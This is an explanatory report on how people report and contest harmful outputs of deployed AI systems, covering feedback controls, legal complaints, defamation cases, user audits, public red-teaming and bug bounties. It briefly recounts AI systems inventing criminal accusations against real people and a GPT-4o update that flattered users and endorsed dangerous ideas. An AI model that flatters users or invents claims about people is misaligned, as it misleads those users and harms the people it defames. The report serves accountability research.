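# Reporting and evaluation channels for the outputs of deployed AI systems

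## What reporting channels are and when they amount to accountability

Reporting channels for AI systems are ways for people to tell someone that a system in public use has produced a wrong or harmful output. They range from the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer to company complaint forms, inboxes for security researchers, public databases of incidents, regulators and courts. Companies want these reports partly because their testing cannot cover everything the public does with a system. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, treat user feedback as a cheap way to monitor and improve products. But people harmed by an output usually want a correction or an explanation, and sometimes money. A channel can work well for the company and still give them none of these, so it matters who receives a report and whether anyone can make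 the company answer it.

### One false summary and the routes around it

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software generates and often places at the top of search results. It contained false claims that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac found out only when the First Nation confronted him. The material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). The First Nation apologised publicly.

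Whoever ran that search was best placed to use Google's own channel. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that users can click the thumbs-down icon under the overview, choose "Report a problem", pick a category, add details in a text box and submit. But the organisers believed what they read, so they had no reason to report it. MacIsaac would have known at once that the overview was false, but he had not seen it.

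A person in MacIsaac's position can run the same search and press the same button. Companies also accept legal complaints. OpenAI lets people mark a ChatGPT message as a "Safety or Legal concern" and runs a separate web form for content that may break the law. Google warns on its *AI Legal Complaint* form, which covers AI features on YouTube, that submitting it does not guarantee any action. People can also go to court, and MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million in February 2026.

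Google served the reader directly in this case, but AI companies often reach users through a business customer. A hospital that buys AI software to write up doctors' appointments, for example, can collect its staff's complaints, take them to the vendor and, if the contract allows, stop paying. A researcher who reproduced the MacIsaac error might try Google's Vulnerability Reporting Program. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that this programme sends content violations to separate channels. The researcher could also write to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes reports about any company's system and already lists the case as *Incident 1316*.

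### Feedback, reports and recourse

The terms "feedback", "report" and "recourse" overlap in common use. Feedback is a rating or comment on an output, which the company may use as it likes. A report tells someone able to act that a particular output or behaviour was wrong or harmful. The same click can be feedback or a report, depending on who receives it. Recourse is a person's practical ability to contest an output and obtain a response or a remedy. A company can collect reports without offering recourse.

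Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of a system. A flaw can exist before anyone is harmed. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. In MacIsaac's case, the flaw was apparently a tendency to merge two people who share a surname, and the incident was the false summary and the cancelled concert that followed. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), an entry in a monitor that classifies news stories automatically, counts the case as an incident because the false summary led directly to reputational and economic loss. The distinction matters because Google can correct the text about MacIsaac without fixing the flaw, which could then affect other people who share a surname.

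The provider develops and supplies an AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work or service. Google is both when it puts AI Overviews into its search engine, whereas the hospital deploys software that another firm provides. An affected person is anyone an output has consequences for, including people, like MacIsaac, who never used the system.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on the institutions of the European Union, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the word "accountability" to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. An actor is accountable to another party, which Bovens calls a forum, when the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court or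 an audit office, or a person such as a superior or a journalist.

Because that definition says "may", Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, not that anyone impose them. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from somewhere other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish an agency but can expose its mistakes to a parliament that can. Even the obligation to explain can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The test is therefore fairly generous, but it still excludes transparency on its own, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it. It also excludes consultation and responsiveness to the public's wishes, which lack justification, judgement and consequences.

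Public agencies owe explanations because of their public role, but a private company owes them only if a law, a contract or its own promise creates that duty.

A thumbs-down button alone fails every part of the test. It sends information from the user to the company, but accountability requires the company to give an account to the user. The company has no duty to explain the output, the user cannot ask questions, nobody outside the company judges whether the output was acceptable, and the company faces no consequences if it ignores the click. For example, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, people review feedback on the Gemini chatbot, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the sender's account. This is good for privacy, but it probably makes it difficult to reply to the sender later.

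A thumbs-down is itself a judgement, and a company that collects enough of them may suffer for it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, about a week after users began complaining online that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, credit the complaints with alerting the company, but also point out that the problem was widespread and easy to turn into a popular post. Many serious faults affect only a small group of people and would not make popular posts.

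MacIsaac, a Juno Award winner, was at least able to get newspaper coverage. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, a Google spokesperson responded in December 2025 that AI Overviews are "dynamic and frequently changing" and that Google uses its misreadings of web pages to improve its systems. The false summary no longer appears, so Google repaired the output, but it gave the press a general description of how the product works that does not explain this particular failure. It is also unclear whether Google apologised. MacIsaac said in December that it had, but his statement of claim, quoted in Narcity's *Alleged defamation*, alleges that Google did not contact him, apologise or make a full retraction.

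The lawsuit would have provided the missing forum, but MacIsaac's side filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). As a result, no court ruled on whether Google was liable.

In a German case that went further, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026 over AI Overviews that falsely linked a publishing house to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it contained claims that appeared in none of the pages it cited. The court also rejected the defence that readers should have checked. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. All of Bovens's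 elements were present, because Google had to defend its conduct before a court that could question it, judge it and fine it for disobeying.

### Who runs the channel

The provider, the deployer or an outside body can run a reporting channel. Dai and colleagues call these first-party, second-party and third-party channels. Each operator sees different evidence and has different powers.

The provider is best placed to find the evidence and fix the problem. It may hold records of what the system produced and for whom, and only it can change the underlying model. But it has no one above it. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) sets out the allegations of Robert Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, which no court has yet tested. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him, and a Google employee contacted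 him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. If the allegations are right, reaching a sympathetic person inside the company did not help him.

A deployer knows less about the model than its developer does, but more about how people use its outputs. A hospital can compare the notes its AI software drafted with its clinicians' edits. In an example from Dai and colleagues, it might discover that the software tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital can warn its staff straight away. It usually cannot fix the software itself, but it can press the vendor to do so with whatever leverage the contract gives it.

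Outside bodies vary most in their power over the company. Some can only record incidents. The entry for Incident 1316, for example, is based on a single newspaper article, and although the database has a place for responses, nothing in the entry indicates that the database can make Google provide one. An ombudsman may investigate and recommend changes, while a court can order the parties to hand over evidence and can award damages or impose fines. A body's independence from the company is therefore a poor guide to how much power it has. Even a non-profit with no legal powers may gather material that a court later uses, which is one reason Dai and colleagues want outsiders to be able to pool many individual reports about the same system.

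### From notice to outside scrutiny

A complaint that runs its full course passes through eight steps:

1. Notice: someone realises that an output is wrong or harmful.
2. Submission: that person finds a channel and describes the output in enough detail for others to identify it.
3. Triage: staff or software sort incoming reports by type, severity and urgency and send each one to the right team.
4. Investigation: the team establishes what the system produced, why, and whether other people received something similar.
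5. Decision: someone with authority decides whether the output broke a rule and what the company should do.
6. Remedy: the company repairs the system, makes good the harm to the person, or both.
7. Reply: the company tells the person what it found and did.
8. Outside scrutiny: a body that the company does not control examines the result and can impose consequences.

Real cases skip steps or take them out of order. Google changed the overview about MacIsaac without any public finding about what had gone wrong, and the change did not restore the cancelled concert. The early steps need particular scrutiny because a failure there hides the need for the later ones. A company may receive no complaints about an output because its system is good or because readers believe whatever the system tells them.

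### Why generated outputs are hard to contest

A bank that refuses a loan makes one decision about one applicant on one date, and normally has a file on it. Someone complaining about generated text has much less specific information to rely on.

Starbuck's claim against Google lists 22 outputs between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after he wrote to the company's legal department on 31 July and 12 August. Four include the false claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and others include accusations of sexual assault, faking military service and shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of it is true. Deleting one of these outputs would not have affected the other 21, so a useful correction has to change how the system answers questions about Starbuck.

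The outputs are also often private. Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged who received any of the statements "or under what circumstances", and a person will rarely know this about other people's conversations with a chatbot. His figure for the audience, 2,843,917 users, came from Google's AI, which weakens it as evidence because he accuses that AI of inventing things. On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case because Starbuck needed only a possible claim at that stage, but warned that proving who received the statements may be difficult. The exchange of evidence before trial could settle the matter either way. In an earlier Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, such evidence confirmed that OpenAI had shown users warnings about accuracy, and the company won.

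Even a well-documented output does not show whether an error was isolated or part of a pattern. Dai and colleagues accept that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system. That experience may be enough to justify a correction for that person, but an investigator who wants to know how often the error occurs needs more reports or access to the company's records.

People may also not know whom to complain to, because the same model may reach them through its developer's website, a direct software connection or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the user's location, yet most reporting forms collect only the name of the model or leave the rest to an open text box. Outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a bad result, which Bovens calls "the problem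 of many hands". One of his answers is to hold the whole organisation responsible without first finding the guilty individual. The Munich court reasoned similarly that Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. This works when one company builds and runs everything, but a patient with a false entry in an AI-written medical note may first have to find out whether the hospital, the software vendor or the model developer can correct it.

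## Rating and reporting outputs inside a product

Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can usually rate or report it inside the product. Most products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons next to the output. Clicking thumbs-down often opens a short form with preset categories, such as "inaccurate" or "offensive", and a text box for details. Many products also have a "Report" option in a menu, and some have a separate form for legal complaints.

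These controls give the company different amounts of information. A bare thumbs-down shows that someone disliked an answer but not why. Categories help staff sort complaints, and the text box lets users explain which sentence was false and what happened as a result. A legal form takes longer to fill out but lets the user make a specific legal claim.

### The controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

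ChatGPT users report a dangerous answer with the same thumbs-down icon they would use for a dull one. The "Safety or Legal concern" option appears only after they tap the icon and then "Select an issue". Users can report a shared conversation from the page where it appears, and an advertisement from a menu on the ad. For GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, they can report either one conversation or the whole GPT. ChatGPT Sites, another OpenAI product, has no built-in reporting option, so people have to use the company's web form to complain about a site.

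Google separates the reporting routes more. Under a Gemini answer, users can click thumbs-down and pick a reason such as "Offensive / Unsafe", or open a menu and choose "Report legal issue". A third option, "Report a problem", is in the help panel and requires users to sign in. Flow, Google's tool for generating video clips, has a similar split. Google's *Report a problem or send general feedback* lists "Send app feedback", "Flag output" and "Report legal issue".

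The separation helps only if people know which route fits their problem. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* recommends thumbs-down for hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. But a model's false accusation against a real person is both a hallucination and a possible legal matter, so a user could reasonably choose either route.

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, also has thumbs icons. When someone clicks one, Anthropic stores the entire conversation, along with settings such as the user's preferred writing style, for up to five years, compared with three for reviewed Gemini feedback. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. It also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat.

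By default, Anthropic does not train its models on conversations from its commercial products, but it may train on a conversation if someone sends feedback on it. An employee who clicks thumbs-down on a wrong answer could therefore allow Anthropic to train on a work conversation that the employer expected to be excluded.

The data Google collects with user feedback depends on the product. When someone reports a Gemini response in Workspace, its office software, Google receives the prompts, the response, and the documents and emails that served as context. When someone gives a thumbs rating in Gemini Notebook, Google receives the prompts, the outputs, and the user's sources and uploads. OpenAI's reporting instructions explain where to click but do not list the data sent with the report.

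Companies have good reason to want this material, because staff can rarely reproduce a failure from a complaint alone, but users need to know what they are sharing. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product designers, recommends a plain statement such as "When you submit feedback, the prompt and response are included". It warns that vague wording like "Help us improve" obscures what people are agreeing to share.

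### How people use the controls

Research on how people use these controls is scarce. Frik and colleagues studied them in three stages, in a collaboration between the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and eBay.

They first inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, as they stood in March 2025. Eight had no feedback mechanism, including AI features from Yelp, Tripadvisor and Walmart. Coverage could vary within one company. Snapchat collected feedback on its My AI chatbot but not on its AI-generated image features, and eBay had no mechanism for its own background generator. For the other 32 products, the researchers recorded 16 aspects of the feedback mechanism's design, such as where the entry point was and whether users could withdraw feedback.

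In the next stage, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal and privacy specialists, assessed 12 of the products. Each employee rated three randomly assigned products on 11 heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging whether an interface is easy to use. These included whether users could easily see where to start and whether the form invited comments on bias and other harms. The ratings used a four-point scale with no middle option. Neither the dedicated AI tools nor the shopping features did better overall.

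Finally, the team built a prototype and tested it with 13 American eBay users aged 36 to 70. In one-hour video interviews, each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature and imagined that it had gone wrong, for example by producing a biased or offensive response. They then tried to report the problem to eBay while thinking aloud.

The most important result for accountability is that participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers, but some passed over them when the problem seemed more serious. These participants looked for a report option in a menu or a link to customer support instead. Others wanted to complain to the chatbot directly. This was especially common among people who thought the thumbs only recorded a vote and did not expect them to open a form.

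When feedback forms offered preset categories, these always covered performance, such as relevance, accuracy and tone. Only some forms also had categories for harm, bias or offensive content, and users sometimes had to look for them below the top level. Frik and colleagues point out that without such a category, people may not realise that the company wants to hear about these problems.

A company can therefore miss serious complaints in two ways. A user who thinks the problem is grave may never open the form, and one who does may find no category that fits. Staff who count complaints by category would then see few reports of harm and might conclude that the system rarely causes any. The first problem could occur with ChatGPT's current design, because users have to click the thumbs-down icon to reach the safety option.

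### Design trade-offs

When Frik and colleagues put a separate flag icon next to the thumbs, some participants could not tell how it differed from thumbs-down. A text link and a five-star scale also did worse than thumbs. The link was easier to miss, and one participant complained that the scale had "too many shades of gray". The researchers recommend thumbs as the main entry point for every kind of problem, plus a "Report a problem" option in a menu for people who do not consider the thumbs serious enough. Menus are harder to notice than icons, but some participants with serious complaints looked there.

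Categories are difficult to word. Several participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and did not think of harassment. Some were unsure what "stereotyping or bias" could mean on a shopping site, and those who chose it also chose "offensive or inappropriate". The team recommends two broader categories, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". These are probably easier to use, but the company can no longer tell from the category whether someone is reporting discrimination or a crude joke.

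Legal categories raise a different problem because participants doubted they could judge whether something broke the law. The recommended label, "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", requires less certainty. The legal forms the researchers inspected usually took more time and effort than ordinary feedback, and some contained far too much text, so people with the most serious complaints may face the most work.

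The recommended form has six to eight categories and makes every detail optional, because users who feel obliged to write an explanation may leave without sending anything. Most participants thought attaching a screenshot could be useful, but many said they probably would not bother. A company that uses this form should get more complaints, but many will contain too little detail to investigate.

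The prototype would give eBay better reports, but it would still not give recourse to users who complain. The guidelines recommend thanking users and, where feasible, linking to customer support, but they advise against promising a personal response. Some participants wanted eBay to be able to contact them, and a few assumed that a switch for removing their user ID from the feedback was for requesting a follow-up.

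### How far the eBay study can be trusted

eBay was closely involved in the research. It funded the work of two of the four authors through a grant and employed the other two. It also reviewed the manuscript and made edits to avoid revealing confidential information, and it plans to use a version of the prototype. On the other hand, the researchers from outside eBay led the project, and they alone planned, ran and analysed the user tests. The finding about serious harm does not flatter the industry or eBay in particular, so there is little reason to think that the company's interests produced it. eBay's influence probably shows more in the question, which was how to make feedback usable for customers and product teams. Whether anyone could hold a company to account for ignoring the feedback was outside the study.

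The small, narrow sample is a bigger limitation. The products were free, popular and available in English, and the evaluators all worked for one company. The 13 users were reacting to imagined problems on a shopping site, and someone whom a chatbot had just accused of a crime might search much harder for the right form. Frik and colleagues looked for design problems and did not measure how common they are, so their results cannot show what share of serious complaints goes missing.

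### Individual ratings and collective concerns

Even a clearer form would still ask one person to judge one answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue in *Constraining Participation* (2024) that this limits what the public can tell an AI company. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after launch. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written comments.

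Those figures do not measure the reporting rate, the share of people who met a problem and reported it. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts, and they used questions about chatbot use and feedback to screen applicants from a paid survey site. Their respondents were mostly young, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn against generalising to all ChatGPT users.

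Among the 152 survey respondents who had written comments, the most common main reasons for doing so were to contribute to AI development, to comment on their own use of the system and to report bugs. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons. Only 11.2% of them, about 17 people, had received any follow-up from OpenAI, though most of those were satisfied with it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this pattern largely to the interface, where users could not submit feedback as a group, discuss it with one another or revise it after learning something new. They conclude that the design encourages quick comments on performance and discourages collective ones.

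The survey does not show that the design caused people to neglect ethical concerns. It did not compare ChatGPT with a product that had a different feedback form, and users may run into more factual errors and bugs than ethical problems. The 2023 form also had checkboxes based on the idea that an AI system should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", so people who wrote comments already had a place to mark harm. Adding a category, as Frik and colleagues recommend, may therefore be necessary but not enough.

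The argument is stronger for problems that no single output reveals. Someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a doctor and gets a man has little reason to complain. If nearly every user gets a man, the system is biased, but each user has seen only one unremarkable picture. Microsoft says in its design guide that bias may emerge only through patterns across users or uses. A button under one picture is a poor way to report such a pattern, even for a user who suspects it, so some researchers want to pool reports from many people.

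Giving groups more influence also has risks. Microsoft's *Pattern 15C*, which advises designers to let users flag each output, notes that some people might report images of same-sex couples as offensive. A company that acted only on the number of flags could make its system more prejudiced. Microsoft recommends handling feedback under a policy that takes account of local norms while reducing undesirable bias, which leaves the company to decide which complaints deserve weight.

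Cooper and Zafiroglu would prefer a continuing dialogue between companies and different groups of the public about what AI systems are for. They also discuss letting users deliberate together on rules for outputs, but accept that this would not fundamentally change who holds power. The company would still decide whether to follow the rules users agreed on.

### What app stores require

App stores are among the few outside bodies that can make developers build a reporting control. Google announced such a rule for Android apps in October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). Under Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy for its Play store, as of April 2026, apps that generate content with AI "must" let users report or flag offensive content to the developer without leaving the app, and developers "should" use the reports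 to inform their filtering and moderation. The policy is therefore firmer about providing a way to report than about acting on the reports, and it does not entitle users to a reply.

The rule also has large gaps. Google applies it to chatbots, image generators and apps that create voice or video recordings of real people. It exempts apps that only host AI content made elsewhere, and productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as email apps that suggest drafts. It also exempts apps that only summarise material that AI did not generate, including search results. Such an app could make the same mistake Google's search engine made about Ashley MacIsaac without having to offer a way to report it.

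The word "offensive" may narrow the rule further. Google's examples of violations include sexual deepfakes, recordings that facilitate scams, encouragement of self-harm and demonstrably false election content. A politely worded answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could be more dangerous than some of these, but it is unclear whether a developer must provide a way to report it.

As of April 2026, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* required apps with user-generated content to have a mechanism for reporting offensive material, provide "timely responses to concerns", and publish contact information. Apple wrote this guideline for content that users post, and it does not mention AI outputs, so it is unclear whether it applies to a chatbot's answers.

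In June 2026 Apple strengthened the same guideline. If Apple finds content that breaks the rules, it will ask the developer to remove it and provide a plan for complying better. Apple may then take the app out of the store until the developer shows improvement, as MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) explains. The guideline also applies to AI apps, and Apple has threatened to remove apps such as the AI chatbot Grok under it.

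This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. The developer has to explain itself to Apple, which can judge the explanation and impose a serious penalty. However, the developer answers to Apple, not to the person harmed, who has no guaranteed part in the process. App-store rules also don't protect people who use a chatbot through a web browser.

### People these channels miss

Every in-product control depends on someone noticing the problem while looking at the output, and the organisers of MacIsaac's concert did not. Omissions are even harder to spot than false statements. In its guide to AI harms, Microsoft warns that users may act on a partial answer as though it were complete because they "don't know what they don't know". Problems are also harder to notice with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Frik and colleagues observe that users of agents increasingly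 watch the system instead of directing it. A user who checks only the finished task may never see the step that went wrong.

Other people notice the error but don't notice the controls for reporting it. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, 78 people had not used any of ChatGPT's three feedback methods, and 34.6% of them said they did not know about the option, which was the most common reason. Some of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected showed the controls only when a user hovered over the output or held a finger on it, and some had no way to submit feedback in the mobile version. Low contrast also made some controls hard to see.

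Users who give feedback are not a random sample. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily ChatGPT users were more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, although both associations were weak. A company that relies only on submitted feedback will give more weight to confident, experienced users unless it corrects for unequal reporting.

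The evidence on privacy is mixed. Most of the 13 eBay users were not very worried about attaching their identity to feedback. But only two mentioned that eBay might also receive data they had not entered, such as their location or purchase history, so some may have been unworried because they didn't know what the company collects. Shopping is also less sensitive than many subjects people discuss with chatbots. To report one bad sentence in a long conversation with Claude about an illness, a user has to send Anthropic the whole conversation, and removing their email address will not help much if the text identifies them.

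Users often cannot weigh this up beforehand. Most of the products Frik and colleagues examined gave no indication of who would see the feedback or what would happen to it. Where a privacy notice existed, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote. Some people may also stay silent because they fear that a complaint will bring in the police or lead to a penalty for someone else. Anonymous feedback would reassure some of them but rule out a reply. Letting people choose between anonymity and a follow-up would suit more of them, although a few participants doubted that a switch for removing their ID would work.

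People who do not use the product have the fewest options. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that a person must prompt ChatGPT before there is an answer to rate. This excludes someone a chatbot has defamed in a stranger's private conversation. If the stranger shares a link to the conversation, the affected person can report it from that page or through OpenAI's web form, but both routes usually depend on the stranger coming forward.

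## Outside testing and flaw reports

To show that an error is part of a pattern, people usually have to try many inputs and compare the outputs, which researchers call auditing. AI companies audit their own products, but ordinary users, academics and security researchers do it too. Outsiders then have to find someone who will act on what they discovered.

### Audits by users

Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping pictures seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They tested it with different images, posted the results and argued over each other's evidence. Researchers call this "everyday algorithm auditing" because it starts with something people notice in normal use. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), an analysis of 17,984 tweets from four such audits, notes that some user-driven audits have led major technology companies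 to change an algorithm or stop using it.

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) examines how people find these problems and why they are often so good at it. Each of the 23 participants spent about an hour on a video call, searching Google Images for harmful bias while thinking aloud. For the next 14 days, they kept a diary of harmful behaviour they came across, or went looking for, in any algorithmic system. Groups of participants later discussed some of the diary cases in workshops.

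The diaries produced 160 reports with evidence, on subjects including gender, race, disability, religion and body type. People's own experience of prejudice heavily influenced where they looked, and discussing cases with others helped them understand what they had found. This helps explain why experts miss things, since an auditor without the relevant background may not know where to look. But users miss things too. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who filled in their screening form and still had half as many men as women, and no volunteer described themselves as very conservative.

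Participants also earned $5 for each diary entry, up to $30. The study therefore shows what people can find when someone pays them to look, which may be very different from what they would report unprompted. The money was probably not their only motive, though. The limit covered six entries each, or 138 in total, so some people kept reporting after the payments stopped.

A collection of examples, however good, is weak evidence of how a system behaves overall. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a tool for people without technical training to examine a whole system. An auditor labels a small number of online comments for toxicity. The tool compares those labels with the ones that individual annotators gave the system's training data, and predicts how the auditor would judge the rest of the comments in a test set. It then shows the topics on which the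 auditor and the system disagree most.

Seventeen non-technical participants used IndieLabel on a popular model for detecting toxic comments. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received less attention. For example, the model missed veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. The tool saves people from labelling thousands of comments by predicting most of their opinions, but those predictions could be wrong. It also needs training data that shows how each person labelled each comment, which a company might be unwilling to share with outsiders.

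### Auditing generative AI

Deng et al. (2025) adapted user audits to image generators with a system called WeAudit. Users explore a model's outputs, compare them, write reports and discuss them with other users. In the main test, 45 users wrote 164 reports, 84 crowdworkers checked them, and 10 AI practitioners thought the reports were useful enough to act on. However, the reports concentrated on race and gender, so WeAudit may be worse at finding other kinds of harm.

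Generative systems accept almost any input, so volunteers can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, therefore gave auditors help from AI agents. One agent suggested tests, another flagged possible failures in the outputs, and a third drafted the report. The 71 auditors tested conversational shopping assistants with and without this help. With it, their attempts to make the assistant fail succeeded 14.2% of the time on average, up from 4.0%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks.

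However, people often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. This is a serious drawback, because users are involved mainly because they can judge whether an output is harmful in context. The agents' suggestions also sometimes narrowed what people tried next. A company that receives more reports from a system like this could be getting less independent judgement in each one.

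Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who work on responsible AI. The practitioners wanted to know which areas the auditors had covered, so they would not mistake an untested area for a safe one. They also wanted the exact steps of each successful attack so they could repeat it after a fix. Four people are too few to represent the industry, and three of the paper's eight authors work at eBay, but both requests would apply to almost any AI product.

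Other projects recruit the public for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system break its rules. At one event at the hacker conference DEF CON, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others. In late 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a pilot with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was open to any adult US resident. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), 457 people enrolled and tried to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as possible from three language models. The pilot's organisers also describe a Singaporean exercise on bias across nine countries and several languages.

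At another DEF CON event, testers received documents explaining what a model was for and submitted their findings with statistical support. An independent panel mediated when the two sides disagreed about whether something was a flaw.

All of these methods rely on testers imagining how people use a system. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that these exercises can miss harms that come from how someone interacts with a personalised tool. For example, a chatbot that remembers months of conversation with a lonely user may answer them differently from a tester with a new account. *MonitrLLM* (2026) tries to get closer to real use by collecting people's actual conversations, along with what they were trying to do and whether they thought the system succeeded. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with educators in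 Hawai'i to design auditing tools around the harms their community experiences.

### Bug bounties and incident databases

Software companies have long had to deal with outsiders who find security holes. Many publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a hole and what the company considers in scope. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports. AI companies have copied both ideas, but mostly for security.

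Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The policies most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorisation and model theft. They most often excluded hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A person who finds that a chatbot invents criminal records will therefore often find that the best-organised reporting channel excludes such reports.

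Google's bounty programme covers attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI's bounty, which Bugcrowd runs, focuses on security flaws. Anthropic launched an invitation-only bounty for model safety in 2024. Longpre and colleagues note that many AI bounties exclude bias, unfairness and misinformation. A few organisations have offered bounties specifically for bias, including Twitter, which in 2021 invited the public to examine its image-cropping software.

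This may be partly because security faults are easier to judge. An attacker either gets into a database or does not, whereas a language model may produce a biased answer in one conversation and a fair one in the next. Companies also update hosted models without showing users a new version number, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce a fault a few days after finding it.

Public incident databases accept a much wider range of problems. Independent researchers run the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which take reports of any kind of harm. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has categories for ethics and performance as well as security. But their coverage is patchy. The AI Incident Database relies on news stories, and its editor Daniel Atherton told Time that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those stories reach the database.

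Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of these systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. In the table, CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and MITRE ATLAS is a project on attacks against AI systems.

| System | Whose products | What it mainly accepts | Anonymous reports | Fields in the form |
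|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | OpenAI | Security vulnerabilities | No | 7 |
| Google's AI programme | Google | Security vulnerabilities | No | 10–12 |
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Anthropic | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | 9–20 |
| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI | Harmful or rule-breaking content | No | 12–15 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | No | 28–45 |
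| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents, mainly attacks | No | 53 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities and other AI failures | No | 10 |
| AVID | Any | Vulnerabilities and hazards, including ethical ones | No | 13–19 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Harms of any kind | Yes | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Any | Harms of any kind | No | 10 |
| OECD framework | Any | Harms of any kind | No | 29 |

The public cannot yet submit reports through the OECD framework, although some governments use it to share information internally. That leaves AVID, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database as the main places to report a biased or defamatory output from any company's system, but none of them can fix the problem.

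### Five obstacles to a useful report

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 to find out why reports get lost. The experts included people who find flaws, as well as people from companies that receive the reports and groups that pass them on. The team identified five problems.

Reporters can struggle to find the right channel. Many AI researchers had not heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers often run two or three inboxes for different problems. People who did find a channel were often unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish their findings. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymity, although 9 had some route to public disclosure.

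The limited scope of reporting programmes is another obstacle. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack, but its programme accepts reports of only three. Reporting systems also sort harms into different categories, which makes reports hard to transfer between them.

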